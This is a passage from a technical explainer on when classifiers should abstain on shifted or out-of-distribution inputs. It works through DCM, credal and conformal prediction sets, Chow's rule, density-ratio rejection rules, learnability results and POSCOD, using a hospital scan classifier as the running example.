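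| Satellite images | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.020 | 0.018 |

DCM was worse calibrated than further training on ID inputs in three of the four tasks, but better calibrated on shifted inputs in all four. Most of the differences are small, and some are within the variation between runs. The difference was large on a mix of tissue slides from all the hospitals, where DCM had an ECE of 0.089, compared with 0.205 for further training.

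The accuracies follow the same pattern. When each network answered the 90% of slides it was most confident about, DCM was right on 82.5% at the outside hospitals and the comparison network on 75.4%. At the training hospitals, the comparison network was slightly more accurate, at 99.7% against 98.6%. DCM's 7-point lead at the outside hospitals is promising but uncertain, because the comparison network's accuracy there has a standard error of 4.2 points. In the other three tasks, DCM led by 0.2 to 2.2 points on shifted inputs.

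### Learning caution from unlabelled OOD inputs

For inputs from new classes, Choi and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as ID data and four other image collections as OOD data, one at a time. The uncertainty set had 5,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images, all unlabeled. The test set had the same composition and sources but different images. They measured the share of ID images that the method wrongly flagged as OOD when it caught 95% of the OOD images.

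| ID data | Ordinary network | Outlier Exposure | DCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 30.9% | 6.6% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.1% | 59.4% | 2.6% |

The methods in all three columns use the MSP to decide what to flag. DCM was less accurate than the ordinary network on ID images, at 93.6% compared with 94.7% on CIFAR-10 and 71.2% compared with 73.9% on CIFAR-100. Choi and colleagues point out that a developer can avoid this loss by using the DCM network only to flag OOD inputs and the original network to label the rest.

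The method also worked on ImageNet, with a vision transformer and an uncertainty set of 25,000 images. In tests with photos of plants and animals from another collection, the share of ID images wrongly flagged fell from 54.1% to 2.6%. With two collections of scenes, it fell from about 73% to 33% and 36%, and ID accuracy barely changed.

These results depend on DCM having trained on images from the same OOD source as the test images. That is realistic for a hospital that has already collected a month of scans from a new machine, but less so for a disease nobody expected.

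Even a matching sample may not be enough if the new classes resemble the old ones. In one test, 50 of the CIFAR-100 classes were known and the other 50 were new. The share of wrongly flagged ID images fell only from 68.8% to 67.3%, the AUROC fell slightly, and accuracy on the known classes dropped from 78.3% to 71.8%. The assumption that known and unknown images are never close to each other is hard to defend here, and training for low confidence seems to have made the classifier less accurate without making it much better at detecting new classes. Results were better when CIFAR-10 was split into five known and five new classes. The share of wrongly flagged ID images fell from 78.6% to 66.0%, and accuracy dropped by less than a percentage point.

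### When the uncertainty set does not resemble the test inputs

In the worst case, the uncertainty set contains only known inputs, so training lowers confidence on those and not on unknown ones. This is essentially label smoothing, a common technique that mixes each training label with an even distribution over the classes. When Choi and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-100, the average AUROC for detecting the four OOD collections fell from 70% without smoothing to 62% when a quarter of each label's weight was spread evenly. DCM reached 99%, so its advantage comes from the unknown examples in the uncertainty set rather than from lowering confidence in general.

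The closest evidence on a partial mismatch is Choi and colleagues' comparison of DCM with Outlier Exposure, since they did not train DCM on one OOD source and test it on another. Outlier Exposure's second set was 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web images over 10,000 times the size of DCM's second set. On CIFAR-10, these generic outliers worked nearly as well as matched ones. On CIFAR-100, they helped moderately with house numbers, reducing the share of ID images wrongly flagged from 58% to 40%, but little with photos of assorted objects, where the share fell from 77% to 72%.

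Training on a matched set can also work less well than training on a generic collection. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, the share was 45.7% for the ordinary network, 28.3% for Outlier Exposure and 57.5% for DCM. A likely reason is that both CIFAR datasets come from 80 Million Tiny Images, so the generic collection contained many images similar to the CIFAR-100 classes, while DCM had far fewer examples to learn from.

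Training on generic outliers such as holiday photos would probably make hospital A's classifier less confident on holiday photos. It would do little to lower the classifier's confidence on a chest X-ray with a nodule, which looks like a normal scan almost everywhere. Choi and colleagues say that their guarantees apply only to inputs that the uncertainty set represents, and that the classifier must be retrained for each new test distribution.

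### Answering with several labels

A doctor who sees a low confidence knows that the answer may be wrong but not which other answers are plausible. A credal classifier uses several probability distributions over the labels instead of one. These distributions and all their mixtures form a credal set. A simple way to build this set is to train several networks from different random starts and keep all their predictions, whereas an ordinary ensemble averages them.

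The classifier drops a label only if some other label beats it under every distribution in the set. This rule is known as maximality. Suppose three networks read the same scan:

| | Normal | Pneumonia | Collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Network 2 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Network 3 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Every network gives "normal" a higher probability than "collapsed lung", so the classifier drops "collapsed lung". Networks 1 and 3 rank "normal" above "pneumonia", but network 2 ranks "pneumonia" higher, so the classifier keeps both and answers "normal or pneumonia". The probabilities have to be compared within each network's row, because the highest for "collapsed lung" (0.30) is above the lowest for "normal" (0.25), even though no network ranks "collapsed lung" above "normal". An ordinary ensemble would average the columns and answer "pneumonia", with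 a confidence of 0.43.

*Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025) instead uses a classifier that returns the smallest group of labels whose total probability is at least, say, 90% under every distribution. In the example, "normal" and "pneumonia" add up to 0.90, 0.90 and 0.70, so the classifier must add "collapsed lung" back because the third network's total is below 90%. This rule returns the labels needed to be fairly sure of including the right one, whereas the first returns every label that could be the best guess.

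Either kind of answer can be useful for a shifted known-class scan, because the right label may be in the group even when the classifier can't pick it out. On a nodule scan, every group of labels is wrong, so the classifier can at best return all of its labels, which a hospital can treat as abstaining.

### Scoring an answer with several labels

Comparing a classifier that can answer with several labels to an ordinary one requires a score for answers like "normal or pneumonia". A common choice gives an answer with k labels 1/k points if the right label is among them, and zero otherwise. Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2011), in *Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers*, derived this score from a betting game. The house accepts bets only on single labels and pays one point for a correct one, so a credal classifier with k labels left must pick one, possibly at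 random. If it favours some labels, the right one might be one it rarely picks. Picking all k equally often gives it the best guaranteed average return, which is 1/k.

The derivation assumes that both sides care only about average winnings, and Zaffalon and colleagues consider this its weakness. They compare a physician who always lists every possible disease with one who always names a single disease at random. Both score 1/n on average for n diseases, although the first is honest about not knowing.

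More generally, an answer with several labels earns the same score as a random guess among them, so an ordinary classifier that picks one label from the same group scores higher if it does even slightly better than chance. Suppose an ordinary classifier labels 100 scans from hospital B and gets 80 right. A cautious version gives the same single answers on 60 scans, 57 of them right, and answers "normal or pneumonia" on the other 40. It scores 57 + 40/2 = 77. The ordinary classifier scores 80 because it was right on 23 of those 40 scans, but it also made 17 more errors than the cautious version.

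Zaffalon and colleagues let the user decide how much a guaranteed half point is worth. A user who dislikes risk might value it at 0.65 of a full point, which gives the cautious version a score of 57 + 26 = 83. They also find that the case for caution weakens as the number of predictions grows, because good and bad luck even out. That may satisfy a hospital that looks at its yearly average, but a patient with only one scan doesn't benefit from the averaging.

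When an input belongs to a new class, such as a nodule scan, the right label is never in the group the classifier returns. The classifier therefore scores zero whether it confidently answers "pneumonia" or lists every label it knows. Rewarding caution on these inputs requires a separate score for abstaining.

### Credal sets on OOD inputs

Caprio and colleagues built their credal sets from three networks and compared them with an ordinary ensemble of three networks of the same type. Their outlier score was the disagreement within the set, measured as the gap between the highest and lowest entropy (a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread). With CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as OOD data, the score's AUROC was 78.0%, against 75.2% for the ensemble. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and other everyday objects as OOD data, it was 73.0%, against 67.0%.

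These modest gains came with worse calibration on ID inputs. The ECE was 0.187 on CIFAR-10 and 0.262 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.037 and 0.057 for the ensemble. Caprio and colleagues take the lowest probability that any of the three networks gives a label, and the lowest of three estimates is usually too low. DCM lowers confidence differently, but it also worsens calibration on ID inputs.

Their classifier also abstains when its total uncertainty is close to the maximum possible for the number of labels. They use an upper bound on that uncertainty to keep the calculation fast, and the bound grows with the number of networks. Once there are as many networks as labels, the bound reaches the maximum and the classifier abstains on everything. This doesn't happen with three networks and ten labels, but a two-label pneumonia classifier built from two or more networks would never give an answer.

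Training several networks is expensive, and often impossible for large models that somebody else trained. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, get a credal set from a single finished network. For each label, they add a constant t to its raw score on every training example and check how well the network still fits the training data. They keep all the shifts for which the likelihood of the training labels stays above a chosen fraction α of its original value. The smallest and largest of these shifts then give a range for the label's probability on a new input. A shift of t changes a probability of p_k to

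p_k·e^t / (p_k·e^t + 1 − p_k)

If the allowed shifts run from −0.5 to 0.5, a probability of 0.50 becomes a range of 0.38 to 0.62, while 0.99 becomes about 0.98 to 0.99.

The formula also shows a limit of the method. The allowed shifts depend only on the training data, so the range for a new input depends only on the probability the network already gave it. If a nodule scan and an ordinary scan both get 0.99, they get the same narrow range. Consistent with this, Hofman and colleagues show a model trained on biomedical images that misclassified a melanoma with high confidence and a narrow credal set.

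They tested the method with CIFAR-10 as ID data, again using the entropy gap as the outlier score. The table compares its AUROC at α = 0.95 with those of a credal set from 20 networks and a method that uses the same single network's internal features to measure how unusual an input is.

| OOD data | Decalibration, one network | Credal set, 20 networks | Internal features, one network |
|---|---|---|---|
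| House numbers | 0.885 | 0.957 | 0.973 |
| Scenes | 0.862 | 0.916 | 0.969 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.854 | 0.916 | 0.873 |
| Clothing | 0.907 | 0.952 | 0.892 |
| ImageNet | 0.826 | 0.890 | 0.969 |

Decalibration did worse than the 20 networks on all five collections, but training was much faster. One network took 36 minutes, and even ten took about six hours. The internal features did far better on three collections, which fits the earlier point that a network may contain signs of unfamiliarity that don't show up in its probabilities. Hofman and colleagues add that a familiarity score can flag a strange input but, unlike a credal set, doesn't identify which labels remain plausible.

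Performance depends heavily on α. For house numbers, the AUROC fell from 0.885 at α = 0.95 to 0.744 at 0.8 and 0.415 at 0.6. An AUROC below 0.5 means the method tended to rate the familiar photos as more uncertain than the house numbers. A developer with only ID data could easily choose a bad value without noticing, because lowering α also widens the ranges, which makes them more likely to contain the true probabilities.

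### Conformal prediction sets

Caprio and colleagues' guarantee for their groups of labels holds only if the true distribution lies inside the credal set, which a developer can't assume for an unfamiliar input. Conformal prediction gives a guarantee without any assumption about the network. Suppose hospital A sets aside 99 labelled scans and records the probability that the classifier gave to the right label on each. To accept a 10% error rate, the hospital uses the tenth-lowest probability as a cutoff, say 0.15. For a new scan, the classifier returns every label with a probability of at least 0.15.

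If the new scan comes from the same source, the probability the network gives its right label is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 values. It falls below the cutoff only if it is among the ten lowest, so the answer contains the right label with a probability of at least 90%, however poor the network is. Papers call this figure "coverage", although the word means something else in work on abstaining.

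The argument requires the 100 scans to be exchangeable, meaning every order of them is equally likely. A scan from hospital B breaks this condition because its right label tends to get a lower probability and so rank near the bottom. Suppose the classifier gives the right label a probability below 0.15 on 25% of hospital B's scans. The answers then contain the right label for the other 75%. They never contain it for nodule scans. In the earlier stream of 800 scans from hospital A, 100 from hospital B and 100 with nodules, the answers contain the right label for 720 + 75 + 0 = 795 scans, or 79.5% instead of the promised 90%.

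The classifier doesn't reliably return more labels for unfamiliar scans either. If the network assigns the two labels probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 on a nodule scan, the classifier returns both, which gives the hospital some warning. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, it returns a single wrong label, as it would without the conformal step.

Lowering the cutoff would help with hospital B's scans but produce more double answers everywhere. It can't help with the nodules, because even a classifier that returned both labels for every scan would miss the right one on a tenth of this stream. For shifted inputs from known classes, developers can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to the calibration scans that look most like hospital B's, as long as the same image implies the same diagnosis at both hospitals. The correct weights come from the density ratio, which is how likely a scan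 is at hospital B divided by how likely it is at hospital A. Developers can't estimate that ratio from hospital A's scans alone.

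## The best rule for a mixed stream, and the data needed to learn it

The best rule for deciding when to abstain on a mix of ID and OOD inputs also uses the density ratio. It combines the ratio with a rule for ID inputs alone, which C. K. Chow developed for character recognition in 1957.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and abstaining costs c, a number between 0 and 1. Let p(y|x) be the true probability that input x has label y. The most likely label is wrong with probability 1 − max p(y|x), so giving it costs that much on average. The classifier should therefore abstain when

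1 − max p(y|x) > c

If hospital A considers a referral to a radiologist a fifth as bad as a wrong answer, c is 0.2, and the classifier should answer only when the most likely label has a probability of at least 0.8. No other rule has a lower average loss, because this one chooses the option with the lower expected loss for every input.

A real classifier only estimates the true probabilities, but if it is calibrated, 1 − c is still the best threshold a hospital can set on the classifier's confidence. This holds only for inputs from the distribution on which the classifier is calibrated.

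### The rule for mixed inputs

Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, added OOD inputs to the calculation. They look for the classifier and the abstention rule that together minimise

(1 − c_in − c_out) · P_ID(wrong answer) + c_in · P_ID(abstain) + c_out · P_OOD(answer)

P_ID and P_OOD are probabilities over inputs from the two sources. The weight c_in penalizes abstaining on an ID input, c_out penalizes answering an OOD input, and the remaining weight penalizes a wrong answer on an ID input. Every answer to an OOD input counts as a mistake, as if all OOD inputs came from new classes.

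As with Chow's rule, the best decision for each input is the cheaper one. Answering input x with the most likely label adds (1 − c_in − c_out) · p_ID(x) · (1 − max p(y|x)) + c_out · p_OOD(x) to the total, and abstaining adds c_in · p_ID(x). Dividing both by p_ID(x) gives the rule. The classifier should abstain when

(1 − c_in − c_out) · (1 − max p(y|x)) + c_out · p_OOD(x)/p_ID(x) > c_in

The first term is the chance of a wrong answer if the input is ID, and the second contains the density ratio. Each term is weighted by its penalty. The right side is the penalty for refusing an ID input. If the ID source never produces x, the classifier should abstain. When it answers, it gives the label with the highest ID probability.

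Setting c_out to zero removes the density ratio and leaves Chow's rule, with c equal to c_in / (1 − c_in). If c_in and c_out add up to 1, the rule no longer depends on confidence, and the classifier becomes a pure outlier detector that abstains whenever the density ratio exceeds c_in / c_out.

The table applies the full rule to three inputs with c_in = c_out = 0.1, so the classifier should abstain when the left side is above 0.1. It also shows the decisions under Chow's rule (c_in = 0.1, c_out = 0), which abstains when the chance of error is above 0.11, and with an outlier detector (c_in = 0.1, c_out = 0.9), which abstains when the density ratio is above 0.11.

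| Input | Confidence | Density ratio | Left side | Full rule | Chow's rule | Outlier detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.013 | answer | answer | answer |
| B | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.165 | abstain | abstain | answer |
| C | 0.99 | 3 | 0.308 | abstain | answer | abstain |

Input B looks familiar but is ambiguous, and the outlier detector does not detect the ambiguity. Input C is probably OOD if the two sources are equally common, but Chow's rule accepts it because the classifier's confidence is high.

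With these penalties, the full rule accepts an input only if the classifier's confidence is at least 0.875 + 0.125 × the density ratio. The required confidence is 0.875 for an input that only the ID source produces and 0.94 for one with a ratio of 0.5. Above a ratio of 1, no confidence is high enough. Two separate thresholds, 0.875 for confidence and 1 for the ratio, would accept some inputs that the full rule rejects. For example, an input with a confidence of 0.93 and a ratio of 0.6 passes both, but the full rule requires a confidence of 0.95 at that ratio, so the classifier should abstain.

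### Where the OOD share comes in

The density ratio between the two sources does not depend on how often each one occurs. Input C is three times as likely under the OOD source as under the in-distribution source. If half the stream is OOD, 75% of inputs like C are OOD, but if only 2% of the stream is OOD, about 6% of them are. The rule's weights therefore have to include the OOD share π.

Suppose any wrong answer costs 1 and any abstention costs c, whichever source the input came from. The same derivation then says to abstain when

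(1 − max p(y|x)) + (1 − c) · π/(1 − π) · p_OOD(x)/p_ID(x) > c

With c = 0.1 and π = 0.2, the left side for input C is 0.685, so the classifier should abstain. With π = 0.02, the left side is 0.065, so the classifier should answer. A hospital that doesn't know π can't tell which choice is correct, even if its probabilities and density ratio are perfect.

Narasimhan and colleagues set a limit on the share of all inputs that the classifier may refuse, then derive c_in and c_out from that limit, the penalty for answering an OOD input, and π. In their experiments, they assume that the developer knows π, which they consider realistic for companies that can inspect logs of past inputs. They also report that their method tolerates errors in π.

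### Why exact ID probabilities are not enough

Even when a classifier's ID probabilities are exactly right, it can be confident on out-of-distribution inputs, so its confidence can't always replace the density ratio. For example, suppose half of the scans in a stream have a bright spot, and the true probabilities are as follows.

| | Normal | Pneumonia | Nodule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bright spot | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
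| Bright spot | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

The training data contain no nodule scans. Among the scans they do contain, "normal" is nine times as common as "pneumonia" whether or not there is a spot, so the best possible classifier gives "normal" a probability of 0.90 in both cases. On ID scans, it is right 90% of the time and therefore perfectly calibrated.

Any threshold on the classifier's confidence makes it answer every scan or none. If it answers 2,000 scans, half in distribution and half out, it is right on 810 without a spot and 90 with one, or 45% of the total. The density ratio is 9 for scans with a spot and 0.11 for those without. With c_in = c_out = 0.1, the left side of the full rule is 0.98 and 0.091, respectively. The classifier should therefore answer only the 1,000 scans without a spot, and it would be right on 81% of them.

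The confidence doesn't reflect the nodules because the classifier, to get ID probabilities, in effect divides the true probability of each known label by the total for all known labels. For a scan with a spot, this turns 0.09 into 0.90. Narasimhan and colleagues describe the general problem, in which some classes are missing from training, and show that the division can even give a missing class higher confidence than the known ones. They simulated four classes of points and hid one from the classifier. The hidden class got much higher confidence than the others, so refusing the least confident inputs would have refused the wrong points. The largest raw score, which some detectors use instead of the MSP, failed in the same way.

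These are constructed cases, and confidence usually does contain some information about new classes. *SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) tested an ImageNet network on five collections of photos from outside its classes. The network's MSP separated them from ImageNet photos with AUROCs of 72% to 88%. So a threshold on confidence often helps, but calibration on ID data does not guarantee this.

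### A fixed share of ID answers

Since π is usually unknown and may change over time, Franc and colleagues chose a version of the problem that does not involve it. A hospital decides what share of its ID scans the classifier must answer at a minimum, T_min. Subject to that, the classifier should minimise

(1 − α) · (error rate among answered ID inputs) + α · (share of OOD inputs answered)

where α sets the relative importance of the two. To find the best rule, think of each input as having a cost and a benefit. Answering it raises the objective, but it also adds ID probability towards the required share. The cheapest way to reach T_min is to start with the inputs that cost least per unit of ID probability and continue until the share is large enough. That cost is proportional to

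s(x) = r(x) + [α · T_min / (1 − α)] · g(x)

Here r(x) is the chance of a wrong answer if the input is ID, and g(x) is the density ratio. The classifier answers when s(x) is below a cutoff λ, and may have to decide at random whether to answer when s(x) equals λ. With α = 0.5 and T_min = 0.9, the weight on g is 0.9, and s(x) is 0.055 for input A, 0.245 for B and 2.71 for C.

On a chart of r against g, a straight line separates the inputs to answer from those to refuse. The rule that Narasimhan and colleagues derived also gives a straight line, possibly with a different slope. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023), an earlier paper by Franc, Prusa and Paplham, proves that several formulations of the problem have the same class of best rules. Methods that reduce each input to a single outlier score are not in this class, and neither is SIRC, a well-known formula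 for combining two scores.

Neither the weight on g nor the cutoff depends on π, and the hospital can set the cutoff using ID scans alone. But even with a fixed share of ID scans answered, the error rate over the stream still depends on π.

### What ID data cannot teach

To use either rule, a developer needs the density ratio, but ID data contain no direct information about p_OOD. Franc and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn the problem from ID data alone, unless it has only one way of choosing when to abstain and so nothing to decide. They use the standard "probably approximately correct" (PAC) definition, under which an algorithm learns the problem if, given enough examples, it very probably finds a solution close to the best one. The number of examples may depend on how close the solution must be and how probable success must be, but the same number must suffice for every possible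 ID source, OOD source and OOD share.

For example, suppose half of hospital A's scans are dark and half are bright, the classifier labels both perfectly, and it must answer at least half of them. If all OOD scans are dark, the best rule is to answer only bright scans, which lets through no OOD scans. If all OOD scans are bright, the best rule is to answer only dark ones. Hospital A's scans are the same in both cases, so an algorithm that learns only from them will choose the same rule in both, and that rule can't be the best one each time.

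If the classifier answers a fraction u of dark scans and v of bright ones, it needs u + v to be at least 1 to answer half of all ID scans, so u or v must be at least 0.5. However many ID scans are available, it therefore answers at least half of the OOD scans in one of the two worlds, when it could have answered none.

The proof builds on *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), in which Zhen Fang, Yixuan Li and colleagues study a closely related problem with a fixed penalty for each kind of mistake. They prove that no algorithm can learn it from ID data for all distributions. Franc and colleagues take any instance of their problem and construct an instance of the older one with the same best rule. They set the OOD share to α, the penalty for answering an OOD input to T_min and the penalty for refusing an ID input to λ. They then show that a nearly optimal solution to their problem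 is also nearly optimal for the older one. An algorithm that could learn their problem could therefore learn the older one, which is impossible.

The theorem is about the worst case over all distributions. A method that uses only ID data can still work well on the OOD inputs a particular hospital receives, as many do on benchmarks, but its success depends on an assumption about those inputs, stated or not. Franc and colleagues conclude that it is futile to look for an efficient learning algorithm that uses only ID data and makes no assumptions.

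### Which assumptions would be enough

In the example with dark and bright scans, OOD inputs look exactly like some of the ID inputs. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the 2022 paper, shows that such overlap makes learning impossible in general, whether success is measured by average loss or by AUROC. It also shows that, without overlap, OOD detection with fully connected neural networks is learnable if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition because each pixel can take only a limited number of values, but the number of possible images is enormous.

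In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) ask what conditions besides the absence of overlap would make OOD detection learnable. They also relax the definition of learning. The algorithm must still get as close as desired to a perfect detector, but the number of examples it needs may depend on the unknown source, so nobody can state it in advance. The table gives their main results for algorithms that see only ID data.

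| Assumption | Learnable? | Can the number of examples be fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| ID and OOD inputs do not overlap | no | no |
| There is a gap wider than τ between them | yes | yes, if ID inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| They do not overlap, and one source has a smooth density | yes | yes, if ID inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| They do not overlap, and ID inputs fill a convex region | not in two or more dimensions | no |
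| The same, and ID inputs also have a density | yes | no |

If every OOD input is more than τ away from every ID input, then any input within τ of an ID training example must be ID. A detector that accepts only such inputs never accepts an OOD input, and as the number of training examples grows, it also stops rejecting ID inputs. Without this gap, an OOD input could be arbitrarily close to any training example, and no finite set of examples would be enough to locate the boundary.

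A smooth density has a similar effect. If ID inputs are common at some point and their density cannot change abruptly, they must also occur nearby, so OOD inputs cannot occur there. If ID inputs fill a convex region, one without holes or dents, everything between the training examples must also be ID.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks have properties of this kind. This is plausible for far-OOD inputs, such as heart scans sent to a chest classifier, but hard to defend for a nodule scan that differs from a normal one in a small patch. The algorithm also needs τ or the degree of smoothness as an input, and a hospital can't measure either without OOD scans. These results cover only OOD detection, so the classifier would still need Chow's rule for ambiguous ID scans.

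### Learning from an unlabelled mixture

Instead of assuming what OOD inputs look like, a developer can collect some. Clean samples are rare, but a classifier in use already receives a mixture of ID and OOD inputs, and recording them costs little. DCM uses the same kind of data to lower confidence. Franc and colleagues use it to estimate the density ratio, with a method called POSCOD:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled ID scans.
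2. For each scan, take one minus the MSP as the estimate of r, the chance of a wrong answer.
3. Pool the ID scans with the unlabelled scans from the stream, and mark each with the set it came from.
4. Train a second classifier to tell the two sets apart.
5. Use this second classifier to estimate the OOD share of the stream.
6. Convert its output for each scan into an estimate of the density ratio g, and add r and g using the weight in the formula for s(x).
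7. Choose the cutoff λ so that the required share of ID scans passes.

The second classifier learns how common each kind of scan is in the stream compared with the ID set, without learning which scans are OOD. That ratio is (1 − π) + π·g. Suppose π is 0.2 and both sets have the same size. Input C has a density ratio g of 3, so its stream-to-ID ratio is 0.8 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, which means the stream contains 14 scans like C for every 10 in the ID set. The method recovers g from this ratio by computing (1.4 − 0.8) / 0.2 = 3.

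This requires π, which the method can also recover. Scans that only hospital A produces appear in the stream eight times for every ten in the ID set, because only 80% of the stream is ID. No kind of scan can have a lower ratio than that, so the lowest ratio reveals the OOD share. To build this into the second classifier, Franc and colleagues model the probability that a scan came from the ID set as

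1 / (1 + a + exp(θ·φ(x)))

where φ(x) stands for the features that the first network computes (plus a constant), and the training sets a and θ. With a = 0 this is the usual sigmoid function, which can get arbitrarily close to 1. But even the most typical ID scan might have come from the stream. With two equal sets and π = 0.2, the probability that it came from the ID set is at most 1/1.8, or 56%. The extra number a creates this ceiling. Here it is 0.8, from which the method calculates that π is 0.2.

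POSCOD makes two assumptions. The first is that the formula fits the data reasonably well. It is exact if the features of ID and OOD inputs follow normal distributions with the same covariance. The second is that no fixed part of the OOD source looks exactly like the ID source. If half of the OOD scans were indistinguishable from ID scans, the method would count that half as ID.

Franc and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet with mixtures that were half OOD. They computed their objective, with α = 0.5, for every required share of ID answers. The table gives the area under the resulting curve in per cent, where lower is better. SSB-Hard and NINCO contain near-OOD photos, such as a marbled newt when the classifier's classes include only the common newt. The column for existing methods shows the best result among those tested on each collection.

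| OOD data | MSP | Best existing method | Density ratio alone | POSCOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard | 17.43 | 17.00 | 14.25 | 6.37 |
| NINCO | 13.50 | 12.96 | 16.67 | 7.44 |
| Plants | 9.27 | 6.76 | 12.70 | 4.16 |
| Textures | 12.26 | 6.95 | 13.19 | 4.38 |
| Assorted photos | 11.05 | 8.66 | 15.65 | 6.48 |

POSCOD did best on all five. Its estimated density ratio did worse than the MSP on four of them when used alone, because a density ratio can't identify the ID photos that the classifier gets wrong. The gain came from combining the two, as the theory predicts.

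The comparison favours POSCOD because it had trained on other photos from the same OOD collections, whereas the existing methods had not. Its advantage also shrinks as OOD inputs become rarer in the mixture. On SSB-Hard, POSCOD's area rose from 5.88 when half the inputs were OOD to 17.20 when 10% were, slightly worse than the best existing method's 16.01. These three figures appear to come from settings tuned on the test photos, so they are somewhat optimistic. On the plants and textures, POSCOD kept its lead even at 10%.

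A hospital might have an OOD share closer to 2%. Scans like C would then appear in the stream 10.4 times for every 10 times in the ID set, and the most typical ID scans 9.8 times. Telling these rates apart would require very many scans. Franc and colleagues expect the method to fail when the OOD share is close to zero.

It can also fail when the share is large but the new classes resemble the old ones. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, POSCOD had an area of 8.93, worse than the 6.70 for the plain MSP and 5.41 for a detector based on distance to the training images. Estimating the density ratio from actual OOD images reduced the area to 3.66, so the rule was sound and the problem was learning the ratio from a mixture. DCM also did worse than the ordinary network on these datasets.

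Narasimhan and colleagues also learn the density ratio from a mixture, but they estimate the OOD share from a set of inputs known to be ID. They tested their method on CIFAR-100 with a mixture that was only 10% OOD. They measured the area under a risk–coverage curve in which answered OOD inputs count three times as much as ID errors. When the OOD inputs in the mixture and the test came from the same collection, the area was 0.20 to 0.23 across six collections, compared with 0.31 to 0.39 for the MSP.

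When the OOD part of the mixture consisted of random web images instead, the results varied more. On photos of places the area was 0.305, compared with 0.199 for the matched mixture. On house numbers it was 0.289, which was worse than the 0.205 from a version of the rule that used no OOD data. The two mixtures also differed in their OOD share, so the mismatch may not explain the whole difference. Still, a density ratio learned from last year's OOD scans applies only to OOD scans of the same kind. The estimate holds if their share changes, but if a new kind appears, the hospital has to collect a new mixture.

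### A guarantee for a given batch of inputs

Unlabelled inputs have uses besides estimating a density ratio. In *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) assume that a classifier has n labelled training examples and a batch of n unlabelled test inputs. It can examine the whole batch before deciding which inputs to answer. A wrong answer incurs a loss of 1 and abstaining incurs a loss of c, as in Chow's rule.

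The method starts with a classifier h that makes no mistakes on the training data. Other classifiers in the same family also fit the training data perfectly, and any of them might be the true one. For each possible set of inputs to refuse, the method finds the candidate that, if true, would mean h makes the most errors on the rest of the batch. It then chooses the set with the smallest worst-case loss.

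The alternative of abstaining whenever any candidate disagrees with h can be far too cautious. Suppose each of 1,000 test inputs has a different candidate that disagrees with h on that input and no other. This rule would refuse all 1,000. But only one candidate can be the true one, so h makes at most one mistake, and the method of Kalai and Kanade answers everything. If instead a single candidate disagrees with h on 100 inputs from a region that the training data missed, answering them might incur a loss of 100, while refusing them incurs a loss of only 100c.

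For two labels, a developer can search for the worst candidate with ordinary training software. The developer trains a classifier on many copies of the correctly labeled training data, plus the test inputs that h would answer, each given the opposite of h's label. The resulting classifier still fits the training data but disagrees with h on as many of these test inputs as possible. This requires software that always finds the best fit, which neural network training does not guarantee.

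Kalai and Kanade prove that the expected cost per test input is at most

c · TV(P, Q) + 2d · log₂(3n) / n

P and Q are the training and test distributions. TV is the total variation distance between them, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The number d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. If a fraction π of the stream is OOD, the distance is at most π, so the first term is no more than the penalty for abstaining on every OOD input. The second term is the usual error from learning from limited data. With c = 0.2, π = 0.2, d = 10 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07.

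The method achieves this without requiring knowledge of P, Q or which inputs are OOD. It also works against an adversary who sees everything and replaces some of the test inputs. With high probability, the loss is then at most c times the fraction replaced, plus a similar term to account for limited data.

This doesn't contradict the theorem about ID data, because the method uses unlabelled test inputs and relies on strong assumptions about labels. Kalai and Kanade assume that the true labels come from a classifier in a known family, without noise, and that the same input has the same label in training and in use. An OOD scan that looks just like an ID scan is then harmless, because the classifier can give it the same label and be right. But in the example with dark and bright scans, every answer to an OOD scan counted as a mistake.

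The assumptions suit pneumonia scans from hospital B better than nodule scans, for which neither label may be right. They also exclude inputs like B in the earlier table, where even a perfect classifier would be unsure. A neural network with millions of weights has such a large VC dimension that the bound would exceed 1 for any realistic number of scans. The result is therefore more useful for showing what unlabelled inputs make possible than for calculating a bound for a particular hospital. In the 2020 paper that Kalai and Kanade build on, Shafi Goldwasser, Adam Kalai, Yael Kalai and Omar Montasser proved that guarantees of this kind require unlabelled inputs.

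## Joining an outlier detector to a calibrated classifier

A developer who has only in-distribution data can't estimate the density ratio that the best rule requires, so they usually substitute an outlier score computed from the classifier itself. Methods differ in how they combine this score with the classifier's confidence, and the most common method barely combines the two.

### Reject-or-classify

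Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz call the standard recipe reject-or-classify:

1. Calibrate the classifier on held-out ID inputs, for example with temperature scaling.
2. Compute the outlier score u(x) of each held-out input.
3. Set a threshold θ at the 95th percentile of these scores, so that 5% of the ID inputs lie above it.
4. In use, abstain when an input's score is θ or higher. Otherwise give the most likely label.

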